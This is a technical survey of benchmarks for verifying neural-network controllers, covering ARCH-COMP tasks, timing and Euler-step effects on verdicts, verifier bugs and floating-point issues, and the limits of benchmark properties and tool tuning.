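Another option is to design the environment so that a tool can read its equations. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) does this by extending the Gym interface so that a program can request the dynamics and constraints in symbolic form. The suite can also add repeatable disturbances to the controls, the measurements and properties such as the robot's mass. To turn one of its tasks into a verification benchmark, someone would still have to specify a trained controller, a set of initial states and a time horizon.

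## Why the same task can receive different verdicts

The verdict for a given controller, initial set and time horizon can also depend on when the controller is assumed to act, how the tool models the motion between those actions, and what counts as an answer. Sometimes a verdict is wrong because of an error in the tool. The ARCH-COMP tasks help to separate these causes because researchers have analysed the same controllers under three different assumptions about time.

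The official tasks use sample-and-hold, but the tool immrax supports only continuous feedback, in which the network updates its output at every instant. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues used one Euler step (a straight-line step) per control period.

| Task | Sample-and-hold | Continuous feedback | Euler steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | verified | verified | verified |
| Navigation, robust controller | verified | verified | verified |
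| Single pendulum | verified | falsified | false |
| TORA, reach goal (both controllers) | verified | verified | false |
| Attitude control | verified | disputed | verified |
| Airplane | falsified | – | false |

### Continuous feedback and the single pendulum

With sample-and-hold control, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the single pendulum leans by no more than 1 radian from 0.5 seconds onwards. Sasaki and colleagues report that when immrax's developers instead simulated continuous feedback from the largest starting angle and speed, the pendulum had not come below 1 radian by 0.5 seconds.

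Both verdicts can be right, as the earlier example ẋ = u with u = −x shows. Suppose x starts at 1 and must be no more than 0.6 after 0.5 seconds. A controller that acts every 0.1 seconds multiplies x by 0.9 each time, so x ends at 0.9⁵ = 0.590 and the property holds. With continuous feedback, x ends at e^(−0.5) = 0.607 and the property fails. Here x shrinks slightly faster under sample-and-hold because the controller keeps applying the correction it chose at the start of each period, when x was larger. The same effect may explain the pendulum result. If so, the pendulum property holds or fails by only a small margin, because the two models usually differ only slightly when the control period is short.

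Continuous feedback can be the more lenient assumption. If the controller in the example acted only every 2.5 seconds, it would multiply x by −1.5 each time and the state would grow without limit, while continuous feedback would still bring it to zero. Controllers that run on computers read their sensors at intervals, so immrax's proofs for cruise control, TORA and navigation do not directly apply to them. The other three tools' proofs for these tasks assume sample-and-hold.

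### Attitude control

The 2026 competition report contradicts itself on attitude control. The property requires a rotating body to avoid a small box of states, but Sasaki and colleagues write that the aim is to show it does not hold. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the property. The table of immrax's results lists it as falsified, but immrax's developers write in the text that they verified it.

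For sample-and-hold, three independent proofs are strong evidence that the property is true, and the remark about the aim is probably a slip. The verdict for continuous feedback is less clear. Sasaki and colleagues name attitude control as one of two tasks where continuous feedback visibly changes the outcome, which supports the table. But immrax's developers show a violating run only for the single pendulum. For attitude control they show an enclosure of the reachable set, and if that enclosure touched the box, the right verdict would be "unknown", not "falsified".

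### How Euler steps make an oscillator grow

The ARCH-COMP organisers define the discrete-time version of each task by forward Euler integration:

x(k+1) = x(k) + δ f(x(k))

Here f is the rate of change of the state, and δ is the length of the step. The rule uses the rate at the start of the step for the whole step.

That is a poor approximation for anything that swings. Without its rotating arm, the TORA cart is a plain oscillator with ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁. Its true amplitude, √(x₁² + x₂²), never changes. One Euler step gives

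- x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + δx₂(k)
- x₂(k+1) = x₂(k) − δx₁(k)

Squaring both lines and adding them cancels the mixed terms and leaves

x₁(k+1)² + x₂(k+1)² = (1 + δ²)(x₁(k)² + x₂(k)²)

Each step therefore multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + δ²). The two tasks in which TORA must reach a goal take 10 steps of 0.5 seconds, so the amplitude grows by a factor of 1.25⁵, or 3.05.

This growth puts the goal out of reach. The cart starts with an amplitude of about 0.88, and no point in the goal region has an amplitude above 0.93. In continuous time the cart reaches the goal, as four tools proved. With Euler steps, x₁ is near −0.98 after the first step, still far from the goal. The arm can change the cart's velocity by at most 0.05 per step, while the Euler error adds about 0.1 to the amplitude. From the second step onwards the amplitude is at least 0.97, whatever the controller does.

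Akinwande and colleagues therefore correctly mark both properties as false for their discrete system, but no network could have made them true. Using 100 Euler steps in each control period would reduce the amplitude's growth to 1.3 per cent over 5 seconds, but a tool would have to process 1,000 steps instead of 10.

The single pendulum probably fails for a related reason. Suppose that the motor gives the pendulum a constant acceleration a from the highest and fastest start, 1.175 radians and 0.2 radians per second. After half a second, the true angle is

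1.175 + 0.1 + 0.125a

Ten Euler steps of 0.05 seconds instead yield

1.175 + 0.1 + 0.1125a

The acceleration changes the angle less with Euler steps because each step uses the velocity from its start. Bringing the angle down to 1 radian takes an acceleration of −2.20 in continuous time and −2.44 with Euler steps, so a controller that produced −2.3 would pass in continuous time and fail with Euler steps.

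A tool that works in discrete time can also miss violations, because it checks the property only at the steps. In the navigation task, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second covers 0.4 metres per step, so it could cut across a corner of the obstacle without being inside it at any step. To adapt CROWN-Reach to discrete time, Akinwande and colleagues removed the part that encloses the motion between steps.

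### A proof that conflicts with the arithmetic

The third TORA task requires the cart and arm to stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues use 20 steps of 1 second each. At that step length, the amplitude of the bare oscillator doubles every two steps, growing 1,024-fold over the run. Yet five of the six tools reportedly proved that the property holds.

Three steps from the centre of the initial set are enough to reveal the conflict. The figures leave out the push from the arm.

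| Step | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| 1 | 0.00 | −1.30 |
| 2 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 3 | −2.60 | 0.00 |

By step 3, the arm can have shifted x₁ by at most 0.3. Even with that shift, x₁ is at most −2.1 from every starting point in the initial set, so every run leaves the permitted range at step 3 under any controller. The property is therefore false for the system as described, and no sound tool could have verified it.

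The tools probably analysed a different system from the one in the paper, perhaps one with a shorter step. Five tools with different methods are unlikely to share a bug, but all five received their equations from the same researchers, so their agreement doesn't rule out a mistake in those equations. Akinwande and colleagues plan to release their source code, which should show the step length they used. Until then, this result is not reliable evidence about the tools or the controller.

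### What counts as solved

ARCH-COMP has 12 tasks. *Closing the Loop* uses nine of them, leaving out VerticalCAS, the double pendulum and CartPole. It still reports on 12 instances because it counts the three TORA controllers and the two navigation controllers separately.

A new tool, CLIPPER, combines the network and the equations of motion in a single graph and computes linear bounds through the whole graph. This preserves the connection between earlier and later states. CLIPPER can also split the set of states in the middle of a run, whereas many tools split only the initial set. In tests on the unicycle and attitude control tasks with 96 pieces each, splitting mid-run as well as at the start made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume, but took longer.

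CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 instances, all except the quadrotor and spacecraft docking, which no tool solved. CORA solved eight. Four instances have properties that are false in discrete time: the single pendulum, the airplane and the two TORA tasks with a goal. To solve any of these, a tool computes the reachable set instead of proving the property.

The researchers chose this definition to compare speed and precision on the same dynamics. A lucky simulation can quickly refute a false property, but that shows little about how well a tool encloses the motion. They therefore switched off the search for counterexamples in CROWN-Reach and bypassed it in CORA.

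The next table separates the proofs from the other results. The last column also leaves out the doubtful TORA instance. The tools OvertPoly and OVERTVerify encode the whole problem as a mixed-integer program and support only four of the instances, mainly because they require ReLU controllers.

| Tool | Solved, out of 12 | Reported proofs, out of 8 | Proofs without the doubtful instance, out of 7 |
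|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 | 1 |

CLIPPER still leads, but by one instance instead of two. The airplane accounts for part of the difference in the "solved" column. CORA's refutation was a complete answer in ARCH-COMP, but *Closing the Loop* counts the airplane as a failure for CORA because CORA could not enclose all the runs.

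CROWN-Reach's low total should also be interpreted with some caution. It verified cruise control in ARCH-COMP but was inconclusive on the discrete-time version, even though the task leaves a wide margin. The adaptation or the settings are therefore a more likely cause than the task's difficulty.

Akinwande and colleagues first ran CORA with one default configuration for every task, then switched to the values in CORA's competition scripts. The switch changed the size of the enclosures but none of the verdicts. For cruise control, they had to use a less precise setting because the competition setting made CORA crash.

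*Closing the Loop* also states some properties more loosely than ARCH-COMP does. ARCH-COMP's quadrotor task requires the altitude to reach a certain range and stay there, and its navigation task requires the robot to be in the goal region at exactly 6 seconds. *Closing the Loop* requires only being in the goal region at some step. Proving this easier property would not prove the official one, even if the discrete model of the motion were exact.

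### When the tool is wrong

All these differences can arise between tools that work correctly. Bugs can also cause different verdicts, and the most dangerous bugs make a tool return "verified" for a false property. VNN-COMP discourages this with a 150-point penalty, but can usually apply it only when another tool finds a counterexample.

Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Different processors may add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, which can change the verdict when an output is very close to the property's limit.

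Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the 2025 competition twice, first accepting only counterexamples that violated the property when the organisers ran them, and then also accepting near misses within a tolerance of 0.000001. The table shows the number of incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the main track.

| Tool | No tolerance | Small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
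| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none under either rule. For each tool in the table, the number of accepted "verified" verdicts fell by exactly as much as the number of errors rose. The extra errors are therefore "verified" verdicts that clash with a newly accepted counterexample. Some of those verdicts may still be correct. If a network's output comes within a millionth of the unsafe set but never enters it, the property is true, yet the tolerant rule treats it as false.

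Neither rule helps if every tool misses the counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks whose counterexamples are known in advance. Its developers train each network to give wrong answers on chosen inputs, but correct and stable answers almost everywhere else. The usual gradient searches tend to miss these inputs, so the tool attempts a proof. If it reports one, it has a bug. The collection has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in three well-established tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

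If a tool gives up on a SoundnessBench instance, the result does not show whether the tool is sound. Ladner and colleagues give running times for only two tools on many of the SoundnessBench instances they list for 2026. SoundnessBench also tests networks in isolation, so it cannot detect a bug in the code that computes bounds on the motion of a car or pendulum. ARCH-COMP has no planted counterexamples that would expose such a bug. In 2020, NNV classed a VerticalCAS case as unsafe that VenMAS had proved safe, and the conflict was noticed only because both tools had analysed the case.

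### Making disagreements easier to resolve

ARCH-COMP runs every tool on the same server, which rules out differences in hardware. It also publishes the code and results, so anyone can rerun a disputed case. Each tool comes in a Docker image, a package that includes all the software it needs. The tools can still analyse different systems, as immrax's pendulum result shows.

The best evidence that a property fails is a validated counterexample. CORA and JuliaReach compute guaranteed bounds around the violating run, whereas CROWN-Reach relies on ordinary simulation. All three tools refuted the properties of the airplane and the "more robust" double pendulum, so those verdicts do not depend on the accuracy of a simulation.

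A "verified" verdict is harder to check from outside. The tool could write out its proof in a form that a separate, simpler program can check, so that users would have to trust only the checker and not the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. They also suggest scoring tools against known answers where a benchmark has them, instead of waiting for another tool to find a counterexample.

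Closed-loop tasks also need a common format. ARCH-COMP distributes the equations in plain form, for example as MATLAB functions, and the properties as text. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a single file that specifies the property, the control period and how the controller connects to the system. A tool limited to continuous feedback could then report that it does not support the task as written. If the file also recorded the time step for discrete versions, readers could check whether the five TORA proofs used steps of 1 second.

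## How far a verdict carries beyond the benchmark

A tool's verdict applies only to one network, one set of equations and one property, even if the tool has no bugs and models the controller's timing correctly. How much an engineer can infer from it about another robot depends on how closely that robot resembles the benchmark.

### The size of the networks

The ARCH-COMP networks are small. According to Sasaki and colleagues, none has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers, and the airplane controller has the most inputs, at 12. The docking controller, one of the largest, has about 68,000 weights. *OpenVLA* (2024), a model that controls robot arms from camera images and written instructions, has about 7 billion, roughly 100,000 times as many.

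Some robots have much smaller policy networks, however. *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a drone that beat three human champions with a policy of two hidden layers of 128 neurons each. The policy takes 31 inputs but has half as many neurons as the docking controller, so its neuron count alone would not rule out a proof. The rest of the drone is harder to include in a proof, because a camera and a separate neural network find the gates, and another program estimates the drone's position. A proof about the policy would have to assume that these estimates are accurate within a known margin.

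In their FABRIC experiments, Akinwande and colleagues retrained controllers for TORA, the unicycle and attitude control at half, the same and double the size used in ARCH-COMP. Quadrupling the number of neurons barely slowed the analysis of attitude control. Forward analysis took 65 per cent longer for TORA and 125 per cent longer for the unicycle, so time still grew more slowly than network size. For the unicycle and attitude control, the middle-sized network took less time than the smallest. Some of these differences may be chance, because there was only one network of each size per task. The largest network had 1,000 neurons, so the results are also weak evidence about networks with millions.

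Changing the method helped more than shrinking the network. For the unicycle, FABRIC computes the set of states the vehicle can be in after 47 of the 50 steps. It then works backwards from the goal to find a set of states from which the vehicle is certain to reach it in the remaining three. If the first set lies inside the second, every run reaches the goal.

For the largest unicycle network, FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the vehicle reaches its goal and another 409 seconds to check that it avoids the unsafe region. Forward analysis, which covers both properties at once, took 2,928 seconds for the same network and 1,303 seconds for the smallest one. On the easier TORA task, FABRIC's backward steps took more time than they saved, and it took about five times as long as forward analysis to prove that the cart reaches its goal.

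### Imitation or reinforcement learning

Many of the ARCH-COMP controllers are not reinforcement learning agents. The table sorts the 12 tasks by what Sasaki and colleagues say about training. TORA appears twice because its three controllers have different descriptions.

| Training method | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | docking, navigation (both controllers) |
| Imitation of an existing controller | unicycle, single pendulum, double pendulum, airplane, attitude control, TORA (ReLU controller) |
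| Unclear or not stated | cruise control, VerticalCAS, quadrotor, CartPole, TORA (sigmoid and tanh controllers) |

The cruise control network probably belongs in the second row, because its description mentions model predictive control, a conventional method that predicts the motion over a short period and picks the best sequence of actions. The unicycle network learned from such a controller.

A verification tool analyzes only the network's weights, so the training method does not affect what a proof means, but it could affect how hard the proof is. A conventional controller's output often changes smoothly with the state, and a network can copy it well without steep slopes. Reinforcement learning often produces policies that jump between the strongest possible actions, because abrupt corrections can earn more reward. Such steep responses make the computed enclosure of reachable states grow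 faster, which can make the proof harder.

The competition results only partly fit this explanation. Proofs for the unicycle and attitude control took between 3 and 11 seconds, while CORA took 412 seconds on the standard navigation controller, and no tool has a full proof for docking. But the "less robust" double pendulum controller was also trained by imitation, and its proofs took between 67 and 825 seconds. The tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of training from these times.

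The two navigation controllers have the same physics and are checked against the same property, but both were trained by reinforcement learning, so comparing them does not show whether the verdict would differ for a network trained by imitation. A direct test would need two networks of the same size trained on the same task, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, and ARCH-COMP has no such pair.

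Training a controller by imitation does not guarantee that it is safe either. Excluding VerticalCAS, the official tasks have two falsified properties, one for the airplane and one for the "more robust" double pendulum, and both controllers learned by behaviour cloning.

### Agents that the suites leave out

Every ARCH-COMP controller is a feedforward network, so its action depends only on its current input. Many robots need memory because their sensors show only part of the situation. Policies with memory usually store it in a hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and uses as an extra input. Marzari and colleagues list these policies among the main open problems in verification.

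Only some hidden states can occur. For example, suppose a robot remembers its previous distance reading and compares it with the current one to judge how fast it is approaching a wall. If the robot moves at most 0.1 metres per step, the two readings can differ by at most 0.1. A tool that lets the remembered reading take any value from 0 to 1 also covers histories in which the robot moved 0.9 metres closer to the wall in one step, and any counterexample from such a history is spurious.

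In this example, a single inequality excludes the impossible histories. But a trained network may store its memory in hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning, and which combinations can occur depends on the policy's earlier actions. Existing methods either replace the memory with a finite list of states or assume known equations of motion. The number of abstract states can grow exponentially with the size of the memory or the length of the run, according to Marzari and colleagues.

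In a team of agents, checking each one separately can miss failures that no single agent causes. Marzari and colleagues allow separate checks by defining a team as unsafe if at least one agent can violate the shared property based on its own observations and memory. But suppose two robots stand on opposite sides of an empty square, and each is proven never to enter an occupied square. Both can enter the empty one at the same moment and collide. To prevent this, the property has to cover the robots' joint behaviour, or a rule has to decide which robot goes first. Marzari and colleagues leave open when separate checks are enough.

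Cruise control and VerticalCAS each include a second vehicle, but it follows a fixed course, so neither task tests how two learned policies react to each other.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models and many recent robot models, are hard to verify for a different reason. A ReLU network is linear as long as the same neurons stay active, but a transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so it has no such linear pieces. Even a single product is hard to bound tightly. If x and y both range from −1 to 1, the best linear bounds on xy at x = y = 0 are −1 and 1, although the product there is 0. Splitting the ranges tightens the bounds, but a transformer contains a very large number of these products.

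Multi-step verification, which includes closed-loop proofs, has some standardised benchmarks. ARCH-COMP has run its neural network category eight times, and its tasks have fixed equations, controllers and properties. Marzari and colleagues' claim that multi-step verification lacks such benchmarks is therefore too strong in general, but it is more accurate for reinforcement learning. Only two of the 12 ARCH-COMP tasks definitely have controllers from reinforcement learning, none has an agent with memory or a team of agents, and none gives probabilities for random events.

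### Uncertain physics and camera images

In an ARCH-COMP task, everything is known exactly except the starting state, the unicycle's tiny disturbance and the pilot's choice of acceleration in VerticalCAS. A real robot's mass, friction and motor strength are known only approximately.

A controller that only just satisfies the single pendulum's property could fail it if the ball were slightly heavier. From the highest and fastest start, the pendulum needs a steady angular acceleration of about −2.2 to come below 1 radian in time. Gravity contributes about +1.8, so the motor has to supply −4.0. If the ball were 10 per cent heavier, the same torque would supply only −3.6, and the pendulum would still lean by about 1.05 radians at the deadline. A feedback controller would probably apply more torque as the pendulum fell behind, so the miss might be smaller.

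Existing tools can handle some of this uncertainty. An unknown mass can be modeled as a constant extra state variable whose initial value lies anywhere in a specified range. JuliaReach treats the unicycle's disturbance this way. Each unknown adds a dimension to the initial set and usually loosens the enclosure, but the proof then covers a range of robots instead of one.

This works only for unknowns that someone has thought to include. It also doesn't show how likely a failure is. A worst-case tool treats a gust of wind that occurs once in ten years like any other gust. Including that gust in the task may make the property impossible to prove, but a proof that excludes it does not apply when the gust occurs. Marzari and colleagues point out that many serious failures come from such rare events over long periods, whereas the ARCH-COMP properties cover 0.4 to 40 seconds.

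Engineers can also monitor a robot while it operates to check whether the assumptions behind the proof still hold. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Marie Farrell and colleagues organised, describes a similar monitor in a simulated warehouse. It checks the distance between a robot and a human operator against limits from robot safety standards. A monitor can only detect a violated assumption, so the robot also needs a safe response, such as stopping.

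Camera images make the property harder to write. A person can specify "a pedestrian is less than 5 metres ahead" as a range of positions, but not as a range of pixel values. One solution is to verify the perception and the control separately. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe using sonar. The vehicle's developers verified neural networks that label parts of the sonar image, as well as some aspects of the closed-loop system.

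A perception proof and a control proof can be combined only if the first guarantees what the second assumes, for example that the estimated position of the pipe is never wrong by more than half a metre. A robustness proof does not guarantee this, because a network can return the same wrong position for an image and every slightly altered version of it. The workshop participants suggest weaker guarantees that hold with some probability for data similar to the training data. The control proof would then hold only with that probability too.

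### Who writes the properties

A verdict is informative only if some reasonable controllers pass and some unreasonable ones fail. The cruise control property is trivial, since a controller that does nothing would pass. In VerticalCAS, no advisory could have satisfied the property from some starting states, so even a reasonable controller would fail.

In the competitions, properties usually come from researchers who develop verification tools or train controllers. They know which statements a tool can process, but not necessarily which failures matter in use. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* recommends consulting a wider group, including regulators, legal experts and people who will be affected by the system without operating it. Some of their requirements may be hard to formalise, such as the report's example that a robot should be polite and let people pass when this is culturally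 appropriate.

Another of the workshop's examples, a robot arm that grasps space debris, shows how engineers can connect ordinary language to a proof. They wrote 20 requirements, on matters such as the choice of grasping point, the force on the target and collisions, in a restricted form of English that specifies precisely what must hold and when. They then proved properties in advance with a program verifier and checked them during operation with monitors. A specialist in robot arms can review a sentence in restricted English more easily than a list of inequalities.

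The engineers also inserted faults to see whether the monitors would detect them. Benchmark designers could test a closed-loop property in the same way, by replacing the controller with one that does nothing, always takes the same action or reacts too late. If all of these pass, the property is too weak. To check whether a property is too strict, designers could look for a sequence of actions that satisfies it from the most difficult starting states.

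Simple consistency checks would also help. In the FABRIC version of the unicycle task, the region where the proof is supposed to apply limits the speed to between −1 and 1, but the vehicle starts at 1.5. This is probably a misprint, because Akinwande and colleagues require all starting states to lie inside that region. A program could detect such a conflict if the task came in a machine-readable file.

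### Choosing the tasks and tuning the tools

ARCH-COMP participants choose the tasks together in an online forum that anyone can join. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing on the tasks required compromises and that the set may favour some tools. The 2026 edition used the same 12 tasks as the year before, and the verdicts were almost unchanged. The main difference was that JuliaReach became faster.

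The developers also adjust their tools to each task. JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from one billionth for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking. Some variation is reasonable, because docking distances are around 100 metres and pendulum angles around 1 radian. But developers can see the tasks in advance, and the competition server gives them immediate feedback on each submission, so they can keep adjusting the settings until a proof succeeds. The results therefore show what each tool can do when experts tune it to a familiar problem, and an engineer with a new robot may get "unknown" from the same tool.

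The organisers defend keeping the same tasks because this makes progress visible from year to year and because several tasks remain open. The first argument is sound, because without fixed tasks nobody could attribute JuliaReach's shorter times to its new code. The second is weaker, because docking and CartPole are the only tasks that no tool has proved or refuted for the full initial set, although individual tools fail on others. Sasaki and colleagues also stress that the competition is not meant to rank tools, and they call for larger networks, richer physics and harder specifications.

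Adding new tasks would matter even to someone who only wants to choose a tool, because the best tool depends on the problem. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from earlier research. He used each tool's default settings, as a new user probably would, and the tests took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. The next table shows the results for ReLU networks without pooling layers. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

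| Images | Tools | Instances | Settled by at least one tool | Settled by every tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 on ordinary processors | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 on ordinary processors | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| MNIST | 3 on graphics processors | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 on graphics processors | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

A single weak tool would be enough to make the last column small, so we cannot conclude from these totals that the tools complement each other. König therefore also measured how many instances each tool solves that the others do not. For example, a tool that solves 85 instances adds only five if another tool already solves 80 of them. On this measure, the leading tools complemented each other.

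König found the same pattern in the 2022 competition. On fully connected networks, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many instances that the other could not. On that year's RL Benchmarks, however, they solved almost the same instances, so the reinforcement learning policies alone would have made the two tools look interchangeable.

König's experiments do not include controllers, but the closed-loop results also depend on the task. CORA verified the quadrotor about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, yet CROWN-Reach proved the "less robust" double pendulum safe while CORA returned "unknown". An engineer whose tool returns "unknown" should therefore try another before concluding that the controller is too hard to verify.

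Organisers could reduce the effect of tuning by keeping the physics and controllers fixed but drawing new initial sets after developers submit their tools. Results would still be comparable over time if each edition also included the old sets.

### Industrial systems and physical tests

In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tried to make benchmarks more like industrial systems by collecting nine larger systems from seven fields, including a parking assistant, a chemical reactor, a wind turbine and a steam condenser. Each system came with a conventional controller, and the researchers trained reinforcement learning agents to replace it, keeping the best agent for each. The systems are models in Simulink, an engineering program that builds simulations from connected blocks, and have between 56 and 919 blocks each. The cruise control model has 297, whereas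 ARCH-COMP describes its two cars with six equations.

Song and colleagues used falsification rather than proof, searching for an input that makes the system violate its specification. The search relies on robustness, a measure of how far a run stays from a violation. In cruise control, robustness could be the smallest value during the run of the actual following distance minus the required one. A result of 5 means the car always had at least 5 metres to spare, and a negative result is a violation. The search tries an input, such as a pattern of braking by the car in front, and then changes it to push the robustness below zero.

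Falsification needs only the simulation's inputs and outputs, so it works on models that a proof tool could not process. But if it finds no violation, the system may still be unsafe. Song and colleagues found that existing methods, designed mainly for conventional controllers, were not effective enough on learned ones. They also found that learned controllers did not always outperform conventional ones, and that switching between the two according to the situation often worked best. A proof about the neural network alone would not cover the combined system, because its behavior also depends on the conventional controller and the switching rule.

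Robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies a property, would be useful in proof benchmarks too. If each task listed the smallest margin over many simulated runs, readers could see whether a "verified" agent came close to violating the property. A large margin for a controller that does nothing would show that the property is easy to satisfy.

Simulink models are still simulations, and physical tests can contradict them. In the debris-removal project, requirements that the system appeared to satisfy in simulation conflicted with the limitations of the physical hardware. None of the systems in the eleven case studies in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, including this one, was a reinforcement learning policy. The case studies are therefore evidence about the gap between models and machines in general, but not about how often verified policies fail on real robots.

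A closed-loop proof makes it unusually easy to test whether the model matches the real system, because the tool has already computed a set that must contain every run of the model from the initial set. Engineers could build the pendulum, start it from many positions in the initial set, and record its angle and speed. If a measurement falls outside the computed set by more than the sensor error, the equations do not describe the real pendulum, and the proof does not apply to it. If every measurement falls inside, the test supports the model, at least for the runs the engineers tried.
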